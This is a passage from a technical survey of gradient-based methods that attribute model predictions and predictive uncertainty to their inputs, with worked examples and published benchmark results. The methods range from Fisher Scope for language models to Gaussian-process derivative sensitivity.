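This is the most that a tiny change in the embedding can move $\mathbf{y}$ along $\mathbf{v}$, per unit of change. Differentiating the single number $\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{y}$ with $\mathbf{v}$ held fixed gives the influence of every token in one backward pass. The choice of $\mathbf{v}$ determines which change in the output the score measures. Suppose $\mathbf{y}$ has two coordinates. Changing the first token's embedding moves only the first coordinate, by up to 5 per unit of change, and changing the second token's embedding moves only the second, by up to 10. The influences of the two tokens are then 5 and 0 for $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0)$, and 0 and 10 for $\mathbf{v} = (0, 1)$.

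Semantic Scope sets $\mathbf{v}$ to the row of $W$ for a chosen token, so it computes the gradient of that token's logit. In one example, the model's prediction that a person was "liberal" depended most on the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" depended most on "the South". Semantic Scope's influence scores are partly arbitrary because logits are. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ changes the scores but not the predictions.

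Fisher Scope explains the whole distribution. The Fisher information about the hidden state is

$$F_y = W^\top\left(\text{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^\top\right)W,$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ is the vector of probabilities, and the direction $\mathbf{v}$ is the eigenvector of $F_y$ with the largest eigenvalue. A small step of $\mathbf{y}$ in this direction changes the distribution more than an equally small step in any other. A shared vector in the rows of $W$ cancels here. Liu and colleagues recommend this version when several continuations are acceptable, as in translation. When a small model translated a difficult line of Dante, its probability was divided among several phrasings, and Fisher Scope linked the prediction to the whole source phrase.

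The KL divergence does not depend on what the tokens mean. Moving a tenth of the probability from "big" to "large" counts as much as moving it from "yes" to "no" if the starting probabilities are the same. An analyst who cares about the distinction between two answers should differentiate the log-odds between them instead.

### The rank-one shortcut

The full sensitivity to a token is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $J_t^\top F_y J_t$, which Liu and colleagues call the total information. It is proportional to the average KL divergence after a tiny nudge of the embedding in a random direction. If $\lambda_i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $F_y$, then

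$$\text{tr}\left(J_t^\top F_y J_t\right) = \sum_i \lambda_i\left\|\mathbf{u}_i^\top J_t\right\|^2.$$

Each term needs its own backward pass. Fisher Scope computes only the first and drops $\lambda_1$, which is the same for all tokens.

This shortcut can reverse the ranking of two tokens. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4 and 1. Token A moves the hidden state only along the first eigenvector, by 1, and token B only along the second, by 3. The total information is 4 for A and 9 for B, but their Fisher Scope scores are 1 and 0. In a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the first eigenvalue made up only about 37% of the sum on average, and the first ten about 65%. Even so, using up to 256 eigenvectors only marginally improved the results of a deletion test. The shortcut therefore seems adequate for finding the most influential tokens in that test, but it is a poor estimate of how much the distribution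 would change.

R-sens used gradients to attribute the full predictive distribution before Liu and colleagues introduced their Fisher and Temperature Scopes, which they state are, to their knowledge, the first gradient-based methods to do so. Paananen and colleagues had also already worked out the R-sens formula for yes/no classification. The total information of a token is the sum of the squared R-sens values of all the numbers in its embedding. Jacobian Scopes add the application to language models, the one-pass shortcut and tests on real text.

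### Temperature Scope

The third version, Temperature Scope, concerns how confident the model is. Liu and colleagues write the hidden state as a length $\beta = \|\mathbf{y}\|$ times a direction $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$. Doubling the length doubles every logit, which sharpens the distribution. For example, with two tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the probability of the first rises from 0.88 to 0.98. This resembles lowering the temperature, a setting users can adjust to make a model's output less random. Temperature Scope sets $\mathbf{v} = \hat{\mathbf{y}}$, so it measures how strongly each token affects the length.

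If the direction stays fixed, a greater length always means lower entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Liu and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\text{Var}_{\mathbf{p}}(\hat z),$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\hat z$ stands for the logits divided by $\beta$. When the model predicts numbers and the distribution is bell-shaped, its variance is proportional to $1/\beta$. They asked a model to continue a chaotic time series and found that its confidence depended most on earlier stretches resembling the latest one. For a random walk, it depended more on recent values. Fisher Scope was less informative for such series because it also counts changes among tokens that are not numbers.

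However, the direction of $\mathbf{y}$ rarely stays fixed. If the logits are the two coordinates of $\mathbf{y}$, turning the vector from (2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41) lowers the first token's probability from 0.88 to 0.5 but leaves the vector's length at 2. Temperature Scope would not detect this loss of confidence. A fixed direction is an especially doubtful assumption for the models in the study. Their last normalisation layer gives the vector a standard length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, so the direction of $\mathbf{y}$ determines its length, and the length cannot change unless the direction does. Temperature Scope may still be a useful score, but in these models it is not the derivative of the entropy.

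### Deleting the influential words

Liu and colleagues tested how well six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, predicted the last word of examples from two datasets. LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word a person can guess only from the full passage. The other dataset contains German sentences from TED talks with English translations. For 1,000 examples from each, they replaced the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of the tokens with vectors of zeros and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell.

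The table shows three of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. A more negative score means a larger fall and so a better ranking of the tokens.

| Method | LLaMA 1B, stories | Qwen 3B, stories | Gemma 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.19 | −1.39 | −1.34 |
| Gradient times input | −1.28 | −1.39 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.34 | −1.06 |
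| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.55 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.41 | −1.20 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, the better of Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope significantly beat the better of integrated gradients and gradient times input, by roughly 3% to 12%. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won on translation with the largest Gemma model. Choosing the best method on the same passages used for the test can make the winner look better than it is, but this does not explain the result, because Fisher Scope alone also had a better average than both older methods in 11 of the 12 combinations.

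Fisher Scope's strong performance is surprising because it does not use the correct word, and the test measures only that word's probability. It also beat Semantic Scope, which does use the correct word, in all 12 combinations. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones that likely predictions depend on. Another possible explanation is that Semantic Scope includes the arbitrary part of the logits and Fisher Scope does not, so some of the gain may come from removing that part rather than from considering the other words. Differentiating the log-odds of the correct word would separate the two explanations, but the study did not include that method.

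A vector of zeros is not the embedding of any ordinary word, so, as in other deletion tests, the prediction may get worse because the input is unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a padding token, which models use to fill up unused space. One of their three versions then had the best or joint best average in all 12 combinations. But the rankings for Gemma depended heavily on the replacement. On translation with the largest Gemma model, Temperature Scope went from last of the five methods to first, and on stories with the smaller Gemma model, all five methods scored between −0.80 and −0.81.

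The zero vector may also have hurt integrated gradients, which used it as the baseline. Near that baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, regardless of what those tokens meant. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats the token at a position as unknown, so it could be any token in the vocabulary, instead of replacing it with a special filler. It then measures how much knowing the actual token raises the probability of the response.

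Fisher Scope is fast enough to try on larger models, since the backward pass in one example took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass 0.069. Because the Gemma and Qwen results differ, the rankings of methods may not carry over to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

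## Which predictors make a prediction uncertain?

R-sens combines changes in a prediction's mean and spread into one score. To find out why a prediction is uncertain, an analyst can differentiate a measure of uncertainty, such as the standard deviation or entropy, instead of the prediction.

### One predictor for the mean, another for the noise

Suppose the outcome has a Gaussian distribution with mean $3x_1$ and standard deviation $e^{x_2}$. Then $x_2$ determines how widely the outcomes scatter, with 95% of them lying within about 2 of the mean at $x_2 = 0$ and within about 14 at $x_2 = 2$. The gradient of the mean is 3 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ in every case, so an EAD would show $x_2$ as irrelevant. The gradient of the standard deviation is 0 for $x_1$ and $e^{x_2}$ for $x_2$.

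R-sens detects both predictors. Its score is $3/e^{x_2}$ for $x_1$ and $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ for $x_2$. It ranks $x_1$ first at $x_2 = 0$ (3 to 1.41) and $x_2$ first at $x_2 = 1$ (1.41 to 1.10). A reader cannot tell from the score of 1.41 that $x_2$ affects only the noise.

Now suppose the model has to learn the coefficient of $x_1$ from data, and the coefficient's posterior has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. The law of total variance from the first section splits the predictive variance into an epistemic part, $\sigma_{\text{epi}}^2(\mathbf{x}) = 0.25x_1^2$, and an aleatoric part, $\sigma_{\text{ale}}^2(\mathbf{x}) = e^{2x_2}$.

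The table gives the derivatives at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, where both parts equal 1.

| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the mean | 3 | 0 |
| Derivative of $\sigma_{\text{epi}}$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Derivative of $\sigma_{\text{ale}}$ | 0 | 1 |
| R-sens | 2.15 | 0.71 |

More data would reduce the uncertainty that comes with $x_1$, but not the noise that comes with $x_2$. Only the separate derivatives show this.

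### Sensitivity of each part

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, average these derivatives over $N$ test cases:

$$I_d^{\text{epi}} = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\left|\frac{\partial \sigma_{\text{epi}}(\mathbf{x}^{(n)})}{\partial x_d}\right|, \qquad I_d^{\text{ale}} = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\left|\frac{\partial \sigma_{\text{ale}}(\mathbf{x}^{(n)})}{\partial x_d}\right|.$$

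Both formulas are EADs with a standard deviation in place of the prediction. They use the standard deviation because it has the same units as the outcome, so the analyst can compare both scores with the ordinary EAD.

Their model is a Bayesian neural network that receives a random number $z$ as an extra input. This number represents unmeasured influences and lets the noise depend on the predictors. For each test case, they draw 200 settings of the weights and 200 values of $z$ for each setting, for a total of 40,000 runs of the network. The variation between weight settings gives the epistemic uncertainty, and the variation within a setting gives the aleatoric uncertainty.

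They first tried the method on 500 simulated cases of

$$y = 7\sin(x_1) + 3\left|\cos(x_2/2)\right|\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

The values of $x_1$ are densest near −4 and become sparser to the right, so only about nine of the 500 are expected to exceed 4. As intended, the method linked the epistemic uncertainty to $x_1$ and the aleatoric uncertainty to $x_2$.

Depeweg and colleagues then analysed eight public datasets. In data from a power plant, temperature and ambient pressure were the main sources of aleatoric uncertainty about the electrical output. They suggest that such a result points to missing variables that interact with these two, and that better measurements might explain some of the noise. In data on a ship's gas turbine, the air temperature and pressure at the compressor inlet had high epistemic sensitivity but almost no effect on the prediction.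 Both were constant throughout the dataset, so the network had no data on the effect of changing them. An operator would have reason to monitor both, although they would rank last by EAD.

A constant predictor can also get a low score. Suppose the coefficient and the intercept in the earlier example have independent posteriors, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2. Then $\sigma_{\text{epi}} = \sqrt{0.04 + 0.25x_1^2}$. Its slope is 0.49 at $x_1 = 2$ but 0 at $x_1 = 0$, where the uncertainty is lowest. If every case had $x_1 = 0$, the score would be 0, although moving $x_1$ in either direction would make the prediction less certain.

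The split also depends on the model. If an analyst fits a straight line with a flexible noise term to outcomes that follow $y = x^2$ exactly, the noise term will absorb the line's errors, and $x$ will have an aleatoric sensitivity even though the outcomes contain no noise. For this reason, Depeweg and colleagues chose the size of each network by its test performance. Li, Qiu and Shi object more generally in *Anchoring Aleatoric Uncertainty* that both parts of the standard split use only model outputs and so mix randomness in the data with errors in the model's form. Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) go further in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* and argue that two categories are too few for the quantities researchers care about. A high aleatoric sensitivity is therefore a reason to look for a missing variable or a missing nonlinear term, but it does not prove that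 the noise is irreducible.

### Gradients of entropy

For classifiers, the usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^C p_c\ln p_c.$$

With two classes and logit $z$, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_d} = -z\,p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ the logit is 0, so the derivative is 0 for every predictor. The entropy is at its maximum there, so the plain gradient fails exactly where the prediction is most uncertain.

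Integrated gradients avoid this, but their result depends on the model's uncertainty at the baseline. In the previous section's classifier with $z = 2x$, the entropy is 0.69 at $x = 0$, 0.09 at $x = 2$ and 0.02 at $x = 3$. The input $x = 2$ therefore gets an attribution of −0.60 with a baseline of 0 and +0.07 with a baseline of 3, so it appears to reduce the uncertainty in the first case and raise it in the second.

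In *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) therefore look for a baseline that resembles the original image but that the network assigns to the same class with almost no uncertainty. They search among images produced by a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images to short codes and reconstructs them. In their full method, the path also runs through reconstructed images, so it avoids the unrealistic images along a straight line.

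To test the maps, they blurred the pixels that supposedly contributed most to the uncertainty and measured how much the entropy fell. The table gives the reduction after blurring 5% of the image information for handwritten digits and 10% for photographs of faces, which the network had to classify as smiling or not.

| Version of integrated gradients | Digits | Smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline, straight path | 51% | 9% |
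| New baseline, straight path | 87% | 22% |
| New baseline, path through realistic images | 87% | 39% |

The new baseline accounted for the whole improvement on digits, while the new path also contributed on faces. The method needs an extra generative network and a separate search for every image. The results also depend on the strength of the blur, and a very strong blur made all the methods look worse.

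### Passing uncertainty back through the network

The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction splits into two parts as well. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, and the epistemic part is the rest, called the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters.

Splitting the total entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts matters in the example with two equally plausible models, whose logits are $2x$ and $-2x$. Their average prediction is 0.5 everywhere, so R-sens is 0 and the total entropy stays at 0.69. At $x = 2$, the aleatoric part is 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0.60. The derivatives of these parts with respect to $x$ are −0.14 and +0.14, which cancel in the total. An analyst would therefore have to differentiate the parts separately to notice that the models disagree more as $x$ grows.

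Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that gradients of such measures are often tiny and give scattered maps. Their method, UA-Backprop, instead divides up the uncertainty in three steps:

1. Split the uncertainty among the classes. For the total entropy, the share of class $c$ is $-\bar p_c\ln\bar p_c$, where $\bar p_c$ is the average probability across the networks.
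2. Pass each share back to the logits of each network, using weights that add up to 1. Most of it goes to the logit of the same class.
3. Compute an ordinary gradient map for each logit, rescale it so that its pixels add up to 1, and multiply it by the logit's share. Then sum the maps over the classes and average over the networks.

The pixel scores add up to the uncertainty because each step passes on the full amount. A random map would also have this completeness after rescaling, so completeness is not evidence that the map is right. The rescaling uses the softmax function, which is never zero, so every pixel gets some of the uncertainty, even a pixel that no network uses.

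Wang and colleagues tested UA-Backprop on four collections of small images by blurring up to 2% or 5% of the pixels. On average, this removed at most 61% of the epistemic uncertainty, compared with 54% for the plain gradient and 57% for FullGrad, a gradient method that also credits the network's bias terms. UA-Backprop uses FullGrad in its third step, so its first two steps seem to add a little. Blur integrated gradients did clearly better than UA-Backprop on two of the collections.

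### Disagreement between explanations

Another approach explains each network in an ensemble separately and then compares the explanations. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, measure uncertainty by the variance of the networks' predictions. If $\mathbf{e}_m$ is the vector of attributions for network $m$, they attribute the variance to pairs of predictors with the covariance matrix

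$$R = \operatorname{Cov}_m(\mathbf{e}_m).$$

If each network's attributions add up to its prediction, the entries of $R$ add up to the variance of the predictions. A diagonal entry is large if one predictor's contribution varies widely across the networks. For ReLU networks and gradient times input, $R$ is half the Hessian of the variance, with each entry multiplied by the values of its two predictors. The method can therefore give nonzero values at a minimum of the variance, where the gradient is zero but the curvature usually isn't.

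The two tape measures make a small ensemble, with $3x_1$ as one model and $10x_1 - 7x_2$ as the other. For a person with readings of (1, 1), both models predict 3, so the variance is 0. Gradient times input gives the explanations (3, 0) and (10, −7), and their covariance matrix is

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 12.25 & -12.25 \\ -12.25 & 12.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The negative interaction cancels the diagonal. The models disagree about each tape measure, but this has no effect as long as the readings agree.

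Bley and colleagues reduce the matrix to one score per predictor by either keeping only the diagonal, which gives 12.25 for each reading here, or summing each column, which gives 0. The column sums describe this person's prediction better, because the prediction has no uncertainty to explain.

But in their experiments, the diagonal did better. For the most uncertain cases, they removed predictors in order of the predictors' scores and replaced them with plausible values given the remaining predictors. A good ranking makes the variance fall quickly, which gives the ranking a low score. The table shows averages over seven datasets for an ensemble of ten networks and for a single network with dropout.

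| Method | Ten networks | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of LRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Covariance of gradient times input, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Covariance of gradient times input, column sums | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| LRP of the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Integrated gradients of the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient times input of the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Plain gradient of the variance | 0.482 | 0.510 |

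The plain gradient came last, but the test measures what happens when a predictor's value disappears, which reflects contribution rather than sensitivity. The column sums scored almost the same as gradient times input applied directly to the variance. In linear networks without intercepts, gradient times input gives exactly twice the column sums, so the two must score the same. The benefit of the covariance approach in this test therefore seems to come from leaving out the interactions. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions are informative only near the original input, and that the test soon moves away from it.

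They also showed how such explanations can guide data collection. They trained five networks to classify faces as male or female, using no photographs of people in glasses. On photographs with glasses, the method attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses, and this share fell after they trained the networks on the missing photographs. A second experiment did the same with hats. They selected the 100 photographs whose uncertainty had fallen most, so the result shows that the method can find a known gap in the training data but doesn't show how often it would find an unknown one.

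### Explaining the noise

The covariance method cannot explain noise that all the networks agree on. If ten networks all predict a mean of $3x_1$ and a noise level of $e^{x_2}$, the variance between their predictions is zero, so $x_2$ gets no score. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues point out this limitation in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2023) and propose a simpler method for noise. They give a network a second output for the variance, train it with a Gaussian likelihood and apply an ordinary attribution method to that output. Engineers can also add the output to an existing network and fine-tune it instead of training a new one. In synthetic data where the real sources of noise were known, this method identified them more reliably than more complicated methods did.

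The analyst must choose a scale for the noise. For $x_2$ in the example, the derivative of the standard deviation rises from 1 at $x_2 = 0$ to 7.4 at $x_2 = 2$, and that of the variance rises from 2 to 109. The derivative of the log-variance is 2 at both points. A few very noisy cases can therefore dominate the average derivative on the variance scale but not on the log scale. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) lists similar choices for Shapley-value methods, from prediction intervals to variances, and notes that each attributes a different aspect of the uncertainty.

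A recent application uses the log-variance. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to correct a spacecraft's gyroscope, which measures rotation but drifts. In the paper's simulations, the drift added up to an error of about 30 degrees in roughly three hours. The network receives one second of readings from the gyroscope and two star trackers, which determine the spacecraft's orientation from the stars. For each axis, it returns a correction and its log-variance. The corrections reduced the average error in the measured rotation rate by about 90%.

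Integrated gradients showed that the gyroscope readings dominated both outputs and that the star trackers hardly mattered for either. Here, unlike in the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the same inputs drive the prediction and the noise. When the researchers added vibration, drift and temporary loss of the star trackers, the predicted noise grew, but the attributions stayed much the same.

De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues suggest that such explanations could help engineers find faulty sensors, but their results are a reason for caution. The star trackers barely appear on the map, so it is unlikely to reveal a fault in one of them. Disagreement among an ensemble of five networks also separated normal from disturbed conditions more clearly than the predicted noise did, and the team has not yet attributed that disagreement to the sensors.

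### Shuffling instead of differentiating

*Model-agnostic variable importance for predictive uncertainty* (Wood, Papamarkou and colleagues, 2023) measures the sources of uncertainty without derivatives. Its entropy-based permutation importance shuffles one predictor's values across cases and records how much the average entropy of the predictions rises. The method works for any model that returns a distribution, including random forests.

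This score is zero for a predictor that is independent of the others, even if it controls the noise. In the example with a known coefficient, the entropy is $x_2$ plus a constant. Shuffling $x_2$ only changes which case has which entropy, so the average stays the same and $x_2$ scores 0, even though the derivative of the entropy with respect to $x_2$ is 1 in every case. Wood and colleagues reveal such effects by plotting the average entropy with the predictor set to each of its possible values in turn. For $x_2$, this plot is a straight line with slope 1.

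Shuffling does detect the effect of breaking the agreement between predictors, which derivatives mostly miss. In the earlier regression on two tape measures, changing one reading from 1 to 0 raised the predictive variance from $1.01s^2$ to $6s^2$, and so raised the entropy by about 0.89, although the slope at the starting point was only $0.01s^2$. Shuffling one reading creates many such mismatched pairs, so both tape measures would get high scores. Wood and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data with ten predictors. When they replaced an irrelevant predictor with an exact copy of an important one, the original and its copy had the highest entropy scores. A high score thus means that a predictor normally agrees with others and so supports the model's confidence.

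### Comparing the methods

Researchers have tested uncertainty attributions in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested attributions with eight metrics on wine-quality data with 11 predictors and on images of handwritten digits. They used the diagonal of the covariance matrix as the attribution and combined it with several explanation methods. To estimate uncertainty, they created an ensemble from a single network using either dropout, which switches off random units, or dropconnect, which switches off random weights.

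The metrics cover five properties. Correctness uses the removal test described above. Consistency means getting the same attribution when the random draws change, continuity means getting similar attributions for similar inputs, and compactness means concentrating the score on few predictors. The fifth property, conveyance, is new and concerns whether uncertainty from a known source reaches the attributions. Schiller and colleagues measure it in two ways:

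- **Rank improvement:** They move one predictor to four standard deviations above its mean and check whether it rises in the uncertainty ranking. A rise from fourth to first place scores 0.75.
- **Conveyance similarity:** They calculate approximately how the random dropout should spread to the explanation, using the derivatives of the explanation, and compare the result with the observed attribution.

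The table shows results for the wine data with dropout. LIME fits a simple model to predictions for randomly altered inputs.

| Metric | LRP | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Sampled Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of the ranking (higher is better) | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Rank improvement (higher is better) | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
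| Conveyance similarity of the ranking (higher is better) | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |
| Removal test (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Instability for similar inputs (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |

LRP and the two gradient methods were far more consistent and conveyed uncertainty much better than Shapley sampling and LIME, which perturb the inputs. The main reason is that Shapley sampling and LIME choose their perturbations at random, so their explanations would differ between runs even for a single fixed network. This variation enters the covariance as if it were model uncertainty. For example, if the networks' disagreement about a predictor has a variance of 1 and the sampling adds a variance of 4, four fifths of the score is sampling noise.

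Schiller and colleagues expected this failure and included the two methods to see which metrics would detect it. The result is therefore a good reason not to combine random explanations with the covariance method, but it does not show that perturbation methods are generally bad at explaining uncertainty. Applying Shapley values directly to a variance output, as Iversen and colleagues do, avoids mistaking sampling noise for disagreement between networks.

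The other metrics do not produce the same ranking of methods. Sampled Shapley values had the best stability score, although they ranked the predictors almost at random, and the five methods scored almost the same on the removal test. On the digits, rank improvement was negative for all four methods tested. The attributions may have been poor, or inverting the colours of small patches may have been a bad way to create uncertainty. The removal test is also hard to interpret, because an unfamiliar replacement value can itself raise the uncertainty.

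The two measures of conveyance had almost no correlation across cases. Rank improvement relies on the assumption that an extreme value should make a predictor a larger source of uncertainty, which is false if the model ignores that predictor. Conveyance similarity doesn't require this assumption, but it only compares the attribution with an approximation of the same calculation. It was close to 1 for LRP and the gradient methods on the wine data with dropconnect, which the researchers had applied only to the last layer. Gradient times input is a linear function of the last layer's weights, so the approximation is exact in this case and a high score is almost guaranteed. Rank improvement would be more useful to an analyst tracing unusual sensor readings, preferably if measured with the kinds of fault that occur in practice.

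## How certain is the sensitivity itself?

When a linear regression uses readings from two tape measures on 100 people, and the readings have a correlation of 0.999, both slopes are very uncertain. If the noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation is about 2.2 for each slope but only 0.1 for their sum. A fitted slope of 3 for the first tape measure is therefore compatible with a true slope of 0 or 6. Neither the EAD nor R-sens reflects this uncertainty, because both treat the fitted slope as exact.

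### The derivative of a Gaussian process

The function values in a Gaussian process are jointly Gaussian, so the quotient $(f(x+h) - f(x))/h$ is Gaussian too, and for a smooth enough process it stays Gaussian as $h$ shrinks to zero. In the notation of the first section, the derivative at a new input $\mathbf{x}_*$ has posterior mean and variance

$$m'_d = \left(\frac{\partial \mathbf{k}_*}{\partial x_{*d}}\right)^{\!\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad v'_d = \left.\frac{\partial^2 k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}')}{\partial x_d\,\partial x'_d}\right|_{\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}_*} - \left(\frac{\partial \mathbf{k}_*}{\partial x_{*d}}\right)^{\!\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{k}_*}{\partial x_{*d}}.$$

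The mean $m'_d$ is the slope of the mean prediction. The variance $v'_d$ is its prior value minus the reduction in uncertainty due to the data. Belakaria, Letham and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Derivative-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis with Gaussian Processes*, point out that the formulas require no observed derivatives and reuse the matrix inverse from the ordinary predictions, the step that takes the most computation.

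The kernel has to be smooth enough for the derivative to exist. According to *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026), a process with a squared exponential kernel has derivatives of every order, while one with a Matérn kernel has $\lceil\nu\rceil - 1$ derivatives, where $\nu$ is the kernel's smoothness parameter. The exponential kernel is a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 1/2$, so its functions have no derivative.

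For the squared exponential kernel, the prior variance of the slope is $\sigma_f^2/\ell_d^2$. Far from every observation, $\partial\mathbf{k}_*/\partial x_{*d}$ approaches zero, so the mean slope does too, and the variance returns to its prior value. In the earlier example with a single observation at $x = 0$, the slope at $x = 3$ has a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 1.00. The standard deviation shows that the slope there is almost unknown, which the nearly flat mean does not show.

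The slope at $x = 0$ also has a standard deviation of 1, because one observation there gives information about the curve's height but not its slope. A second observation at $x = 0.7$ would reduce the variance of the slope from 1 to 0.45. One at $x = 0.1$ would reduce it only to 0.95, because the noise would be much larger than the difference in height between the two points. Without noise, the observation at $x = 0.1$ would reduce the variance to 0.005.

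Belakaria and colleagues use this kind of calculation to choose which simulations to run next. In noise-free tests, they started from five random points and added 30 more. Choosing the points that should reveal the most about the slopes consistently gave more accurate derivative scores than spreading the points evenly or choosing them to learn the function itself. Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2026, *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis*) object that this approach treats the partial derivatives as independent, and they use the derivatives' joint distribution instead. This can matter when slopes are strongly correlated, as in the tape-measure example, where the two slopes have a correlation of −0.999.

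Learning a slope is harder than learning a value. Adding the earlier ripple, $0.01\sin(100\pi x)$, changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but changes the slope by up to 3.14. Liu and Li (2022), in *Optimal plug-in Gaussian processes for modelling derivatives*, prove that for certain classes of smooth functions of one predictor, the posterior obtained by differentiating a fitted Gaussian process converges to the true derivative at nearly the best possible rate. Statisticians had long suspected that this was a poor way to estimate derivatives. The same kernel settings work for the function and its derivatives. The result does not guarantee that a 95% interval contains the true slope 95% of the time.

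### Squaring adds the variance

For any uncertain slope, the variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right)^2\right] = (m'_d)^2 + v'_d.$$

If a slope has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, its expected square is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. The usual practice of squaring the mean slope gives 0.01. Similarly, the expected absolute slope is 0.80, while the absolute value of the mean slope is 0.10.

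The table compares the measures in the example with one observation.

| | $x = 0$ | $x = 1$ | $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean slope | 0 | −0.55 | −0.03 |
| Standard deviation of the slope | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Squared mean slope (plug-in) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Expected squared slope | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| R-sens | 0 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

Uncertainty about the slope raises the expected squared slope, while a wide predictive distribution lowers the part of R-sens that comes from the mean.

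The plug-in value describes the fitted curve. R-sens describes how noticeably a small change in $x$ would alter the predictive distribution. The expected squared slope describes how steep the true function might be, averaged over all functions that remain plausible. An engineer deciding whether to fix an input at a typical value should look at the expected squared slope, because a flat fitted curve doesn't show that the input has little effect if the data barely constrain the slope.

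A high expected squared slope can come almost entirely from the prior. In Cai's example with fitted length-scales of about 1.7 and 140, the prior variances of the two slopes would be 0.35 and 0.00005 if $\sigma_f = 1$. The fitted length-scales therefore largely determine how much a lack of data can inflate each score. The formulas above treat these length-scales as known, so the resulting intervals are too narrow if the length-scales are uncertain.

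### A posterior distribution for each score

Deng, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Uncertainty-aware Nonlinear Variable Selection with Theoretical Guarantees*, extend this calculation to the mean squared derivative $\nu_d$ and to other kinds of model. They write the model as a weighted sum of features, $f(\mathbf{x}) = \boldsymbol\phi(\mathbf{x})^\top\boldsymbol\beta$. In a neural network, the features can be the outputs of the last hidden layer. The features stay fixed, and the weights $\boldsymbol\beta$ get a Gaussian posterior with mean $\mathbf{b}$ and covariance $\Sigma$, as in Bayesian linear regression. Then

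$$\nu_d = \boldsymbol\beta^\top A_d\,\boldsymbol\beta, \qquad A_d = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \frac{\partial\boldsymbol\phi(\mathbf{x}^{(n)})}{\partial x_d}\,\frac{\partial\boldsymbol\phi(\mathbf{x}^{(n)})}{\partial x_d}^{\!\top}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\nu_d] = \mathbf{b}^\top A_d\,\mathbf{b} + \operatorname{tr}(A_d\Sigma).$$

The first term of the expectation is the plug-in score and the second is the average variance of the slope. The posterior of $\nu_d$ is the distribution of a weighted sum of squared Gaussian variables. The easiest way to obtain it is to draw many values of $\boldsymbol\beta$ and compute $\nu_d$ for each.

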